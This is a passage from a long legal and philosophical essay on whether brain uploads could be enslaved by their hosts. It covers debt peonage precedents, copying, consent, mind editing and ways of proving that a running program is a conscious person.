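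United States v. Reynolds (1914) shows how a person working off a debt can be put into new debt again and again. An Alabama court convicted Ed Rivers of petty theft and charged him $58.75 in fine and costs. A farmer named Reynolds paid it, and Rivers agreed to work for him for nearly ten months at $6 a month. Rivers stopped after about a month, and the state arrested him for breaking the contract. A court fined him one cent and added $87.05 in costs. Another employer paid this in exchange for more than 14 months' work. The Supreme Court called the system a "wheel of servitude" and held that it was peonage, even though state law allowed it and Rivers had signed each time.

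The company would argue that B's case differs from that of Rivers, who faced arrest. It would say that it doesn't compel B to do anything and only declines to run her for free, as an electricity supplier can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The comparison would be reasonable if B could move to a cheaper host and still owe the money, because hers would then be an ordinary debt. Her service is compulsory because the company won't let her move to another host while she is in debt, and may erase her if she stops earning money to pay it.

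It is also doubtful that B owes the original $60,000. If she is a new person, that was Ruth's debt, and the company should have claimed it from the estate. The company has a better claim to payment for running her. Courts sometimes make people who could not agree to a contract, such as children, pay for necessities, but at a reasonable price rather than the supplier's price. For B, that would be much closer to $1,440 a month than $5,040.

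If her relatives paid, B would avoid the debt but still not be secure. Marinotti and Lubin observe that in *Upload*, the living account holders are the customers and the uploads are the service they buy. An upload can disappear if the subscription lapses. B would depend on her family's affection and money instead of her own output.

### Trusts set up before death

Ruth could have paid for B's freedom in advance by leaving money to a trust. A trustee would own the money, and perhaps the scan, and would have to use them as Ruth instructed. At a colloquium that Anissimov reported on, a lawyer recommended long-lasting family trusts for cryonics patients, because people who had tried to leave money to their future selves had run into trouble with relatives. The lawyer suggested disinheriting any beneficiary who challenged the trust. The trust could let descendants or a charity make limited use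 of the property in the meantime, and pay everything out if revival proved impossible.

This would be expensive. At the example's actual cost of $2 an hour, running one instance continuously for a year costs $17,520. If the trustee could safely spend three per cent of the fund each year, the fund would need $584,000 to support one instance, or $1,752,000 to support A, B and C. Computing may become much cheaper, but few dying people could count on that.

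The legal weaknesses are more serious than the cost. A private trust normally needs a beneficiary who can take the trustee to court. If B is legally software, she cannot sue, and the trustee could neglect her unless Ruth had appointed someone else to enforce the terms. Many states allow trusts for pets, and some allow trusts for a purpose with no beneficiary, but these purpose trusts often expire after 21 years, and an upload might live longer than that. In Ohio, if the pending bill passed, B could not own anything the trustee tried to give her.

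If the trust owned the scan and the model, B would also be trust property, and Ruth would have written the trustee's instructions before B existed. Those instructions might allow only one instance to run, and B might be the second. The trust deed should transfer all rights in an instance to that instance as soon as the law lets her hold them, and forbid the trustee to sell, edit or erase her until then. People who have already paid for preservation could add these terms now, without new legislation.

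### Owning the machine but not the mind

A trust protects only people who had money and a good lawyer. Everyone else would need a general rule that protects the host's interest in its equipment but limits its power over the person who depends on it. A host could own its servers and engine, charge a reasonable price and stop providing the service after fair notice. It could not lease out, edit or erase an upload, or keep her because of an unpaid bill. If she wanted to leave, it would have to hand over her complete current state and whatever else another host needed to run it.

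Much of this already applies to landlords. A landlord owns the building, can charge rent and can evict a tenant who doesn't pay, though usually only after going to court. English common law let landlords seize a tenant's furniture for unpaid rent, but never the tenant. The host would probably ask instead for the right a garage has to keep a car until its owner pays for the repairs. The rule has to exclude that right, because a host that could hold B as security for her debt would regain most of the power the rule was supposed to remove.

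The comparison with a landlord fails for eviction, because an evicted tenant can still look for somewhere else to live, whereas B stops as soon as her host stops running her. Hospitals are a better guide. Under American law, an emergency department has to stabilise a patient in a medical emergency whether or not she can pay, and the hospital bills afterwards. Some hospitals elsewhere have detained patients until their families paid. In 2015 Kenya's High Court ruled that a maternity hospital in Nairobi had acted unlawfully by detaining two mothers over their bills.

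The company would object that handing B over means giving its engine to a competitor. This concern is fair, and a court could meet it by licensing the new host to use the engine only to run B, for a fee and under a duty of confidence. The company would lose some secrecy, but without such a licence B could leave only with the company's consent, whatever her legal status.

Hosts would also lack the public money that hospitals get for many patients who cannot pay. If B had no money and no other host would take her, the rule could let the company stop running her, as long as it kept her stored state intact and released it to anyone willing to run her on the same terms. Storage is cheap compared with computation, so this would not be a heavy burden. But B could not look for a new host while she was switched off, so someone independent of the company would have to look for one. A government that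 took the rule seriously would probably also have to run some servers itself.

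## Copies, edited minds and consent to servitude

A host that had to let B go could start another copy of her that afternoon from a version saved the week before. Slavery law assumes that each person has one body and one history. Tang lost control of two of her workers when they paid off their debts because this was true of them. The law therefore treats freeing a slave as depriving the owner of that slave, and a person who agrees to serve as providing only one worker. But if one instance of B agrees to work, the host can copy that instance and have as many willing workers as it has computers.

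Copying also makes it hard to say how many people there are. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, mentions parallel instances of one program as a reason digital minds may be hard to count. A court would still have to count them to decide who owned Ruth's house, who owed her debts and how many people the company had enslaved.

### Whether a copy is the same person

Derek Parfit considered a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined surgeons moving the two halves of his brain into two bodies, so that both patients woke with his memories and character. He could not be both, since they were two people, and he had no reason to think he was one rather than the other. He concluded that he would be neither, but he did not regard this as like death. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, quotes his remark that "Two does not equal zero" and his judgement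 that division is about as good as ordinary survival. Parfit thought that what matters is psychological continuity, the links of memory, intention and character between a person now and someone later, and that one person can have these links with two successors.

Others are more willing to call an upload the same person. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that an emulation can be a way of surviving, much like waking from a coma. If they are right, B has a claim to Ruth's property and must answer for her debts, but A and C can say the same. If each instance is a new person, B starts with nothing and owes nothing. If there is no fact of the matter, legislators will have to choose a rule based on its consequences, as they do when they set the age of adulthood.

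Kent warns against assuming that there is no fact about which copy, if any, continues the original's life. Before genetics, people could reasonably have thought that a child's father was simply the man who took on the role. DNA then revealed a further fact, genetic paternity, that many people and legal systems care about. A future science of consciousness might likewise show that only one of several copies continues the original's life, or that none does.

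None of these views gives the company a right to own B. Her claim to freedom depends on whether she is a person, not which person she is, so she can say that she is a human being with Ruth's past without saying whether she is Ruth.

### Three rules for three instances

A legislature that accepted uploads as persons could treat three instances of the same upload as one legal person, treat them as three, or give rights only to the instance that ran first.

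| | One shared person | One person per instance | First instance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | All three own Ruth's house and must agree before selling it | Each gets a third, but a later copy may want a share | A takes everything |
| Debt | If A borrows money, B and C owe it too | A borrower could give the money to a new copy and delete herself | B and C cannot owe money or be owed wages |
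| Punishment | B may go to prison for C's fraud | Only C goes to prison, but a copy she made after the fraud may escape | No court can punish B or C, so a host can use them to commit fraud |
| Voting | One vote between three | Three votes, and a host can create more | One vote, for whichever instance the host started first |

Giving rights only to the first instance is the worst of these. The company decides which instance to start first, so it could keep one contented instance of A as the legal person and put any number of others to work. Starting first also doesn't make an instance a different kind of being from the others. Identical twins come from one fertilised egg, and both are entitled to freedom.

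Treating the instances as one shared person is more plausible. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, for example over intellectual property or a reputation. They point out that people already answer for what they did years ago, and that two instances may resemble each other more than a person resembles her younger self. But collective rights would be dangerous if they extended to freedom. The company could get one compliant instance to sign for all three, or delete B and claim that nobody had died because A was still running.

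It would be better to treat each instance as a person and have everyone who continued from the point of copying inherit the earlier person's property, debts and responsibility for past acts. Whatever an instance did afterwards would be hers alone. B would not go to prison for C's fraud, but a copy that C made the day after the fraud would have to answer for it. The borrower in the table could not escape her debt by copying herself. The rule is still awkward for punishment, because copying a prisoner would create two people who each remembered the crime and had to serve the sentence.

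Voting needs a separate rule, since copies could outvote everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out a similar problem with an equal basic income. As copies joined the scheme, each payment would shrink until it could no longer feed a human, though it could still keep a digital mind running.

Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could multiply the way digital minds can. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably ration births or require parents to post a bond for each child's support. If people could duplicate themselves, the creator might have to share one vote with the duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argue that restrictions we would accept for ourselves may also be fair to digital minds. This seems right for votes and payments, which are worth less to each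 person as the number of claimants grows, but freedom from ownership is worth just as much to each person however many others have it.

### Stored scans and deleted copies

A scan that nobody has run has no thoughts or wishes, so it is hard to see how anyone could enslave it. It still needs some protection, because whoever holds it can use it to create people. Bostrom and Shulman write that with digital minds, software piracy can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. A sensible law would require a licence to hold a human scan, prohibit selling it without the permission of the person scanned, and make it a crime to run it on terms that person had refused.

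Erasing Ruth's only scan before anyone ran it would be more serious than losing a file. If people survive uploading, it would be like letting a comatose patient die. If they don't, the company would have broken a promise to Ruth but killed nobody. The law can require her permission to erase the scan without deciding whether people survive uploading.

A saved copy of B differs from the original scan because B has lived since then. She may have made friends at the client's office and decided that she wants to leave. Erasing the last saved copy of her would destroy all of that. It should count as killing her even though she was not running at the time, just as a patient can be killed while under anaesthetic.

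It is less clear how the law should treat the deletion of one of two identical instances. Kent imagines a dying 21-year-old, Alice, whose brain engineers scan and then run many times in sealed computers, so that every run is the same life down to the last thought. On one view, each run is as valuable as the first. Bostrom and Shulman similarly hold that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one. On a second view, repeating Alice's life adds nothing, which Kent calls replication futility. A milder view, replication inferiority, is that the repeats add something, but less than new lives would. Kent finds it hard to escape the feeling that a billion identical Alices are worth less than a billion different people.

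Kent also argues that a tiny difference, such as a colour looking slightly wrong for a moment, could hardly make a repeated life much more valuable. His argument is about which lives are worth creating, though the company might use it to defend deleting B while she was still very like C. Once someone exists, the law doesn't normally make her right to live depend on how much she differs from anyone else.

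Deletion seems harmless in one case, when two instances of a person are running identically. Engineers sometimes run the same program in step on two machines so that one can take over if the other fails. If the program were a person, switching off the spare would lose no thought or memory, and it would be absurd to call this homicide. A law could treat two instances as one for as long as they ran identically, and as two as soon as either had an experience that the other lacked. This rule is strict, because it would treat deleting an instance a second after it diverged as homicide, even though only a second of someone's life is lost. Courts could impose a lighter sentence when so little is lost. A grace period of an hour would be much more dangerous, because a host could repeatedly create a copy, make her work for 59 minutes and delete her.

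### Hanson's economy and Caplan's slaves

The best-known forecast of an upload economy, the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), describes a world in which emulations, or "ems", make up most of the labour force and biological humans live on their investments. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. Most ems are "spurs", copies made for a single task and ended soon afterwards.

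Competition determines who gets copied. If a brilliant engineer refuses to make more copies of herself for low pay, an equally good engineer may agree, and the second engineer's copies will take the jobs. Wages fall towards the cost of the computing needed to run an em. Eventually, most ems are therefore copies of people who were very good at their work and willing to do it on these terms.

Hanson does not think most ems would be slaves, but his fellow economist Bryan Caplan does. In July 2016, Caplan argued that most humans would not regard ems as human, so the law would not either. Humans would at first control whose brains were copied and what the copies woke up to. If nothing else restrained them, they would follow their own interests and could enslave the copies. Caplan thinks the main selfish reason not to enslave workers is that owners don't know what each worker can do. Copying would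 remove that uncertainty, because an owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, see how much they achieved, and then demand the same from all the others on pain of torture. Breeding ems for docility, as farmers breed livestock, would leave owners with little fear of rebellion.

Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, replies that total control over a worker suits only some jobs, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. In complex work, an owner depends on the worker's judgement and goodwill. He expects most em jobs to be complex, so owners could usually profit just as much by putting ems in debt and letting them choose their jobs. He also found little sign that employers value docility. In personality research, docility correlates with neuroticism, which tends to make people less productive.

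Hanson's history is less reliable than his economics. He puts slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in the American South, but according to the 1860 census, about a third of the people in the slave states were enslaved. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some of the review's statements "simply wrong". Hanson also reports that Southern buyers paid more for a slave with a guarantee against running away, which suggests that they did care about something close to docility.

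Caplan's readers found weaknesses in his scenario. Peter McCluskey pointed out that an owner who checked on fast-running ems once a day would leave them alone for years of their own time. Caplan thinks ems would not be conscious, and that his scenario would therefore be a great outcome for humans, but other readers asked how an em could completely replace a human mind without being conscious.

The two economists disagree less about the law than about the labour market. Caplan's argument assumes that no moral or legal barrier stops the owners, which is a good reason to create one. Hanson's alternative of debt is not very reassuring either, since B's hosting bill could keep her working indefinitely. Hanson also concedes that where slavery was legal, a single enslaved em could supply a whole industry with copies. After enslaving one em, a host could get more slaves without the wars, raids or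 births that slaveholders historically relied on.

Hanson writes in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that Caplan thought the whole forecast depended on which people were emulated, and asked why owners would not choose the most "robot-like" ones. A host that found such people would have less need to threaten its workers, and could tell a court that they had agreed.

### Consent by the original and consent under threat

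Ruth's contract cannot make B a slave, but a court might find the case harder if the volunteer were more willing. Suppose Paul, an accountant who loves his work, asks a company to make a thousand copies of him to do tax returns. He understands exactly what will happen, and every copy agrees to start work when it wakes up.

Copies who can stop working whenever they like are not slaves, even if they are badly paid. But if they cannot stop, Paul's consent doesn't help the company. In *Samuel Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the Supreme Court said that voluntary and involuntary peonage differ only in their "mode of origin". Paul's consent explains how the work began, but a copy who has spent two years preparing tax returns may now want to do something else.

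Even when such consent is genuine, it is a poor safeguard because compliant people can be selected for copying. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" if employers wanted such workers. Agreements from a thousand copies of Paul differ from agreements from a thousand separate people because they show only that one man once liked the idea.

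An instance might also agree because the host will otherwise delete her. This is the easiest kind of consent for a court to reject, because she cannot freely refuse someone who can erase her for refusing. In the Kunarac appeal, extracted by IRMCT, the judges said that circumstances which make it impossible to express consent may be enough to presume that there was none. The Special Court for Sierra Leone later followed them, in a passage quoted by the Case Matrix Network.

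A host could produce a more convincing agreement by asking many copies. Suppose B would agree to a contract only 1 per cent of the time, depending on her mood and how the host put the question. If the host started 300 copies in slightly different circumstances, the chance that at least one would agree is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The host could then delete the other 299 and show the court a calm, unthreatened B who had signed. A judge would need to know how many copies had refused before deciding how much weight to give her consent.

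### Editing a worker until she wants to serve

The company could avoid all this by editing B's mind so that she loves the work, doesn't want to leave and is distressed when anyone offers to free her. She would then honestly tell the judge that she doesn't want to be freed.

Courts have disregarded consent for several reasons, not all of which apply here. One is that a frightened person's agreement is unreliable evidence of what she wants. This does not apply to the edited B, who is not afraid and describes her wishes accurately. Another is that people should not be able to give up their freedom permanently, because they may change their minds. This reason is weaker if the company has made sure that B never will, although her inability to change her mind is part of what the company has done to her.

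The strongest reason for disregarding consent to slavery still applies to edited minds. The Kunarac judges saw enslavement as arising from the ownership that the enslaver claims, whatever the victim wants. Rewriting someone to make her more useful is clearly an exercise of an owner's power, much like altering a machine. The Guidelines of the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery also treat attempts to "forge a new identity", for example by forcing a religion or language on someone, as a sign of control. The passage quoted by Antislavery Law, an online legal database, says that control usually depends on force, deception or coercion, so it could also cover an owner who no longer needs any of them.

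The philosopher Adam Bales explains in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) why the edited B's happiness does not make her free. He borrows a story about two students. Ann is naturally hard-working, while Beth becomes so only when the dean hypnotises her into having Ann's attitudes. They then want the same things, but only Ann governs her own life, because autonomy depends partly on how a person acquired her desires. Paul resembles Ann, and the edited B resembles Beth.

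Bales's main argument is about AI systems designed as willing servants from the start, and he sets aside the overwriting of earlier desires. He thinks creating such servants would be wrong even if nobody owned them and they could leave at any time. He argues that a being whose every wish derives from someone else's wishes lacks self-respect, and that its makers have treated it as a tool. He compares this to a couple having a child in order to sell it into slavery, which would be wrong even if the child's life were better than no life at all.

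Shulman and Bostrom are more open to shaping the preferences of new digital minds. They say that programmers have to give an AI some preferences, so there may be no default to leave alone, and that engineered desires might fit an AI without the inner conflict they could cause in a human. Neither point helps B's host, because a scanned brain has an obvious default, leaving it as it was, and B has all the other human desires that an implanted love of service might suppress.

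The hardest case for slavery law is a company that edits B and then gives up its power over her. It hands her the password, offers her a free transfer to another host and promises never to edit her again. She stays and works for nothing. The company exercised an owner's power when it edited her, but a court might find that nobody possesses her now. The Thirteenth Amendment bans "involuntary servitude", and hers may no longer be involuntary. The amendment also bans slavery, without that adjective, and the 1867 statute on peonage covers voluntary service. Soifer, in *Federal Protection, Paternalism, and the Virtually Forgotten Prohibition of Voluntary Peonage*, argues that Congress meant the statute to protect more than the amendment's first section does. But peonage requires a debt, and B may not owe anything. Legislators should therefore make it a crime in itself to edit an upload without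 her free consent, whatever she says afterwards.

They would also have to decide what to do for the victim. Restoring B from a copy saved before the edit would undo the wrong, but the edited B would object, and overwriting her would repeat what the company did. A better remedy would be to run the earlier B as a free person and keep the edited B running too, giving the edited B an independent guardian and the right to reverse the edit later. If the company edited the scan before first running it, there would be no earlier B to restore. A court would have only Ruth's instructions and the unedited scan to show who B might have been.

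### Proposed safeguards

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests some minimum standards for digital minds that can feel. Such minds should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that they want to leave their circumstances. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also consider banning simulations of living people without their consent. They do not want to delay these rules until people agree on which systems are conscious.

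Because a host can restart a digital person from an old save, they propose considering a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. Without this ban, B could refuse a job on Tuesday, and the host could restore her from Monday's save with no memory of having refused. The ban should also cover any version saved before she objected, or the host could use an earlier save.

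These standards would be a real improvement, but the ability to say she wants to leave does little for B unless the host must then let her go. MacAskill and Moorhouse are cautious about granting more rights, because more powerful digital people could make it easier for AI to take control from humans. But a right to leave one employer gives B very little power of that kind.

Copying needs its own consent rule. The law could require permission from both the original and the instance that the host wants to copy. It could also make the host set aside enough money to run each new instance for a reasonable time. Shulman and Bostrom's bond for parents would work well here, because the host chooses to copy B. The rule would also make the 300-copy trick expensive. Exact backups should be exempt as long as nobody runs them, because B may need one if her server fails.

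Editing could defeat all of these protections, since a host could remove B's wish to refuse, to leave or to object to being copied. Bostrom and Shulman propose that an earlier saved version of a digital mind should see the effects of a change and be able to veto it. This would let B correct an edit she had wanted but misjudged. The veto works only if the saved version predates all the host's tampering, so someone other than the host would have to keep that version.

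## Proving that a running program is a person

Laws against copying or editing an upload without her consent would help B only if a court accepted that she was an upload. The company could claim that she is a chatbot trained on Ruth's emails. Her lawyers might then have to show where the program came from, how closely it reproduces Ruth's brain, and whether it is conscious.

A program's origin, its accuracy as a model of a brain, and its consciousness each need separate proof. The company might have scanned Ruth's brain but built a bad model from the scan, and on some theories of consciousness even a perfect model would feel nothing. What must be proved also depends on the legal claim. An exemption from a state exclusion law would depend mainly on the program's origin, while a claim to Ruth's house would need proof that the scanned brain was hers. Consciousness matters most to a judge who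 thinks slavery is wrong because of what the slave experiences.

### Scan records and fingerprints

The best evidence of a program's origin is the company's records. A complete set would cover each step from Ruth's contract to the first version that ran, including the microscope images, the tracing of her neurons, the corrections and the settings that modellers chose. Lawyers call an unbroken record of who held a piece of evidence its chain of custody. A gap matters because someone could have swapped in a different file at that point.

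Cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, can show that nobody has altered a file. A standard calculation turns the file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one pixel of one image gives a completely different string, and finding two files with the same string is practically impossible. Suppose the company deposited the fingerprints of Ruth's images with a notary on the day it made them. Years later, an expert could recalculate the fingerprints and confirm that the images had not changed. The notary would not need to see the images at any point.

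But the company could just as easily fingerprint a forged scan. An expert would want to compare the scan with a record from outside the company, such as an MRI from Ruth's hospital. The folds of the cortex differ from person to person, so the shape of the brain in the company's images should match the hospital's. B will no longer match the fingerprint of the version that first ran, because learning has changed her connections. The expert would have to start from that version and follow the company's logs forward.

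The company could destroy the evidence more easily than forge it, and could cite the cost of storage as its reason. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, the raw images of one human brain would fill at least an eighth of all the digital storage in the world in 2025. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold, but the archive would still be huge. A US federal judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records would have hurt the side that lost them, but only if that side meant to deprive its opponent of them. A company that deleted the images to save money would probably avoid that instruction. A statute could require hosts to keep the fingerprints, the logs and a random sample of the images for as long as any instance exists.

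### Checking the model against the brain

The simplest test of fidelity is structural. An expert retraces a sample of neurons in the images and counts how many connections are wrong in the model.

A model can have the same wiring as a brain and still process information differently. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, examined 50 models of the fly's visual system that shared the same wiring and were trained to estimate how a scene is moving. Dhawan switched off the output of two groups of cells, T4 and T5, which real flies use to detect motion. In 40 of the models, the response under test survived in no more than two of eight film clips. It survived in more clips in the other ten, so they were evidently relying on different cells. Dhawan cites work by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar showing that recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can reveal which model is right. Somebody would have had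 to make those recordings of Ruth's brain before she died.

Activity tests compare a model with recordings of brain activity. A brain never does the same thing in exactly the same way twice, so Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed in 2008 that researchers ignore any error smaller than this natural variation, which they called the noise floor. In ZAPBench, a test for models of larval zebrafish, the model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity and must predict the next 30 seconds for each of more than 70,000 neurons. The best records of Ruth's brain might come from scalp electrodes, each of which records the combined activity of millions of neurons. A chatbot has no simulated neurons to compare with even these records, but a crude brain model might match them quite well.

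*Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) argues that even accurate predictions of normal activity are not enough, because a model can fit what a brain did and still be wrong about how it would respond to interference. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) also calls for models to predict the effects of lesions and other disturbances. Researchers can silence a fly's neurons and check whether the model responds as the fly does. Doing this to B would mean disabling parts of what may be a person's mind, and using a copy would expose the copy to the same harm. Researchers would also have nothing to compare the result with unless Ruth had once had a similar injury.

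Showing a program an optical illusion is a gentler kind of interference. Real flies turn when they see a certain stationary pattern of light and dark gradients. Dhawan showed this pattern to the 50 models in two orientations. Three models passed in each orientation, but none passed in both. Many of the models responded to a different illusion much as flies do, but so did ordinary image-processing networks with no fly wiring. An illusion therefore helps to identify an upload only if a program without a brain model would fail the test.

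Everyday behaviour is the easiest thing to test but the weakest evidence. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) warns that a model with the wrong structure can look right if the tests cover too narrow a range, as a test based on writing office reports would. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, makes a similar complaint about Eon's virtual fly in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argues that validation should check whether a model's internal activity corresponds to the animal's, whatever tasks the model can perform. It also asks whether a supposed upload carries a particular individual's memories.

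Emulation researchers have not agreed on how faithful an emulation must be, so a court would have to choose a threshold, and it should not choose a very high one for personhood. A woman who has had a severe stroke may differ from her former self more than B differs from Ruth, and she is still a person. Low fidelity is a better reason to doubt that B is Ruth than to conclude that B is not a person.

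### Memories nobody else had

B's lawyers would probably want to show that she knows things only Ruth knew. The best questions are about events that somebody can check but that Ruth never wrote down, such as what Ruth and her sister buried in the garden as children. A model trained on Ruth's diary would have to guess the answers. If it had a 1 in 100 chance of guessing each one correctly, its chance of getting five in a row would be 1 in 10 billion.

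This rules out luck, but the company could still cheat. It could question instance C in private and pass her answers to a chatbot, then show the court that a chatbot can pass the test. It could also delete the childhood memory from B the night before the hearing. Ruth could have made coaching harder by leaving sealed questions with a lawyer before she died. The examiner would still have to cut the program's outside connections during the interview, or C could supply the answers live.

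Real people also forget and misremember things, so a few wrong answers should not count heavily against B, and a perfect score might be a little suspicious.

### The case that a faithful emulation is conscious

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of. If they are right, a faithful emulation of a conscious brain is conscious. Kent points out that this conclusion does not follow without functionalism.

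Functionalists' best-known argument, made popular by the philosopher David Chalmers, is a thought experiment about replacing a brain one neuron at a time. Surgeons swap each of Ruth's neurons for a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, until no neurons are left. Because each chip does its neuron's job, her behaviour never changes. Her consciousness must have vanished suddenly at some point, faded while she went on insisting that nothing was happening, or survived. Functionalists conclude that it survived, because it is hard to believe that one neuron could make all the difference, or that she could be so wrong about her own mind for so long. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) describes a version in which the replacements run on an outside computer, so the patient ends up as an upload.

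*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which opposes functionalism, presents the argument as an induction in which one chip makes no noticeable difference, so a whole brain of chips makes none either. In that form the argument looks weaker, because small changes can add up, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Opponents can accept that consciousness fades as chips are added. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) attributes this view to the philosopher John Searle and contrasts it with that of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Minsky asked why anyone should think that a simulation claiming to be conscious was lying. Searle could answer that the simulation would be mistaken rather than dishonest.

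### Integrated information and biology

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is the most direct threat to B's case. On this theory, a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, a quantity written Φ (phi). Φ is high in brains, which are full of feedback connections, but low in a conventional computer, where each transistor responds to only a few others whatever program is running. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch therefore concluded that a simulation of every neuron and synapse in a human brain on such a computer would experience nothing, even if it behaved just like the original.

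Shanahan tests this with a thought experiment in which someone secretly replaces Tononi's brain with a digital simulation, tortures the result, and then restores the biological brain. If the theory is correct, nobody felt any pain. Shanahan then offers Tononi $10,000 to go through it again, with the memories wiped before the biological brain is restored, and doubts that any supporter would accept. Refusing would not show that the theory is false, since a person might believe it and still not want to risk being wrong. But a court deciding B's case would have to take much the same risk, and someone else would suffer if it was wrong.

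His other, stronger objection is that people who declare that they are conscious have not measured their own Φ, and its value plays no part in producing the words. The simulated Tononi would make the same declaration through the same chain of causes. It is hard to see how, under the theory, the real Tononi could know that he is conscious while the simulated one is wrong.

The theory would also make B's status depend on the hardware. The same model might be conscious on chips whose physical circuits had feedback like a brain's, but not on ordinary servers. If the law adopted the theory, a host could end B's personhood by moving her to ordinary servers.

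Supporters of biological views raise a separate doubt, because they think consciousness depends on something that living bodies do and computation does not, perhaps metabolism or the flow of charged particles across cell membranes. Modellers could simulate these processes in B's software, but the simulated metabolism would not burn any sugar. Searle compared a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anything wet. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report led by Google DeepMind researchers, replies that this argument assumes its conclusion. Computers only simulate storms but actually do arithmetic, and the dispute is over whether consciousness is more like a storm or more like arithmetic.

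More tests of B would not settle the question, because both sides expect a faithful emulation to behave exactly as Ruth would. Chandaria and colleagues suggest estimating a probability instead. Their method groups theories by the level of description they treat as decisive, from outward behaviour and computation down to physical causes and the living body. An assessor weights the levels and then combines the evidence at each. For current language models, the method gave probabilities from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions used, and the authors warn against reading this as a measured range.

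A faithful upload would leave less room for disagreement. The evidence from B's behaviour and computation would be as good as the evidence from a human being's, so the conclusion would depend mostly on whether behaviour and computation are enough for consciousness. A judge who thought there was a 60 per cent chance that they are enough should put the chance that B is conscious at about 60 per cent or higher.

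### The indicator method

The most widely used method for assessing AI consciousness was designed for systems very unlike B. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 co-authors published it in 2023, and *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) summarised it for general readers. The method takes scientific theories of human consciousness and derives from each a list of indicators, which are features to look for in a machine's design. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, so investigators look for a mechanism that does this. The 2023 version had fourteen indicators.

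Butlin, Long and colleagues set out the latest version of their indicator method in 2025. They still draw on several theories of consciousness and use the indicators to raise or lower confidence that a system is conscious, not as a pass-or-fail test. They also keep the working assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that the theories sometimes imply contradictory markers, and that people who hold biological views of consciousness reject the working assumption.

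The method looks at an AI system's design because what AI systems say about themselves is unreliable. It relies on theories of consciousness that researchers developed by studying humans and other mammals, so when a machine has something only partly like a global workspace, nobody knows whether the missing part matters. Chandaria and colleagues call this the Specificity Problem.

Most of this difficulty disappears for a faithful emulation. B has every computable feature of Ruth's brain, including any workspace it had, so checking the indicators would add little to a good test of fidelity. The method would be more useful for an incomplete upload. If the modellers left out most of the feedback connections, or a host froze the model's learning, the indicators would help an expert say for which theories the change mattered. But the method assumes that computation is enough, so it can't answer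 the company's best objection, which is that computation is not enough.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) objects that a system could have many of the indicators while the infrastructure around it maintains its apparent life story. It instead looks for a single causal history that belongs to the system and that the system can't transfer to anything else. B's childhood is such a history if she continues Ruth's life. Her time on the company's servers is less clearly one, because the company can rewind it.

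### What B's own word is worth

We normally learn that people are in pain because they tell us. Chandaria and colleagues explain that this works badly for current AI because its makers train it to imitate how humans talk. It will therefore produce human-sounding reports of feeling whether or not it feels anything. The same words from someone who had never heard anyone describe pain would be much stronger evidence.

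Ruth also learned to talk about pain from other people, but she had pains before she had words for them, and she learned to connect the two. If B is a faithful emulation, the processes that produced Ruth's reports also produce B's, and a court should give B's reports about as much weight as it would have given Ruth's, apart from any doubt about whether computation is enough. The program's origin therefore affects how far a judge can rely on what it says.

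If Ruth's emulation were incomplete, a company could attach a language model to make it speak fluently, just as Eon left its fly's walking to a separate controller. The words "I want to leave" might then come from the language model. An expert would need to check which part of the program produced the sentence, and whether the wording changed when the brain model's activity changed.

Silence is also poor evidence that an upload is not a person. Patients with complete locked-in syndrome are conscious but cannot move or speak, and a company could leave an upload in the same state by disconnecting her outputs.

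### A test applied to 10,000 programs

An apparently accurate test can be wrong about most of the programs it flags as uploads. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 programs are uploads, and that a test correctly flags 95 per cent of uploads but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of other programs. It would flag 95 uploads and 990 of the 9,900 other programs, so only about 9 per cent of the 1,085 flagged programs would be uploads.

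Retesting the flagged programs would help. The table assumes that each further test is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the others.

| Tests passed | Uploads still flagged | Other programs still flagged | Chance that a flagged program is an upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| Two | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Three | 86 | 10 | 90% |

In most civil cases, a claimant must show that her claim is more likely than not to be true. A program that had passed two of these tests would still fall just short of that standard, and by the third test 14 of the 100 uploads would have failed at least once. Real tests would also not be independent. The same fluent chatbot could pass three interviews, but an interview, a check of the scan records and an inspection of the running model would tend to go wrong in different ways.

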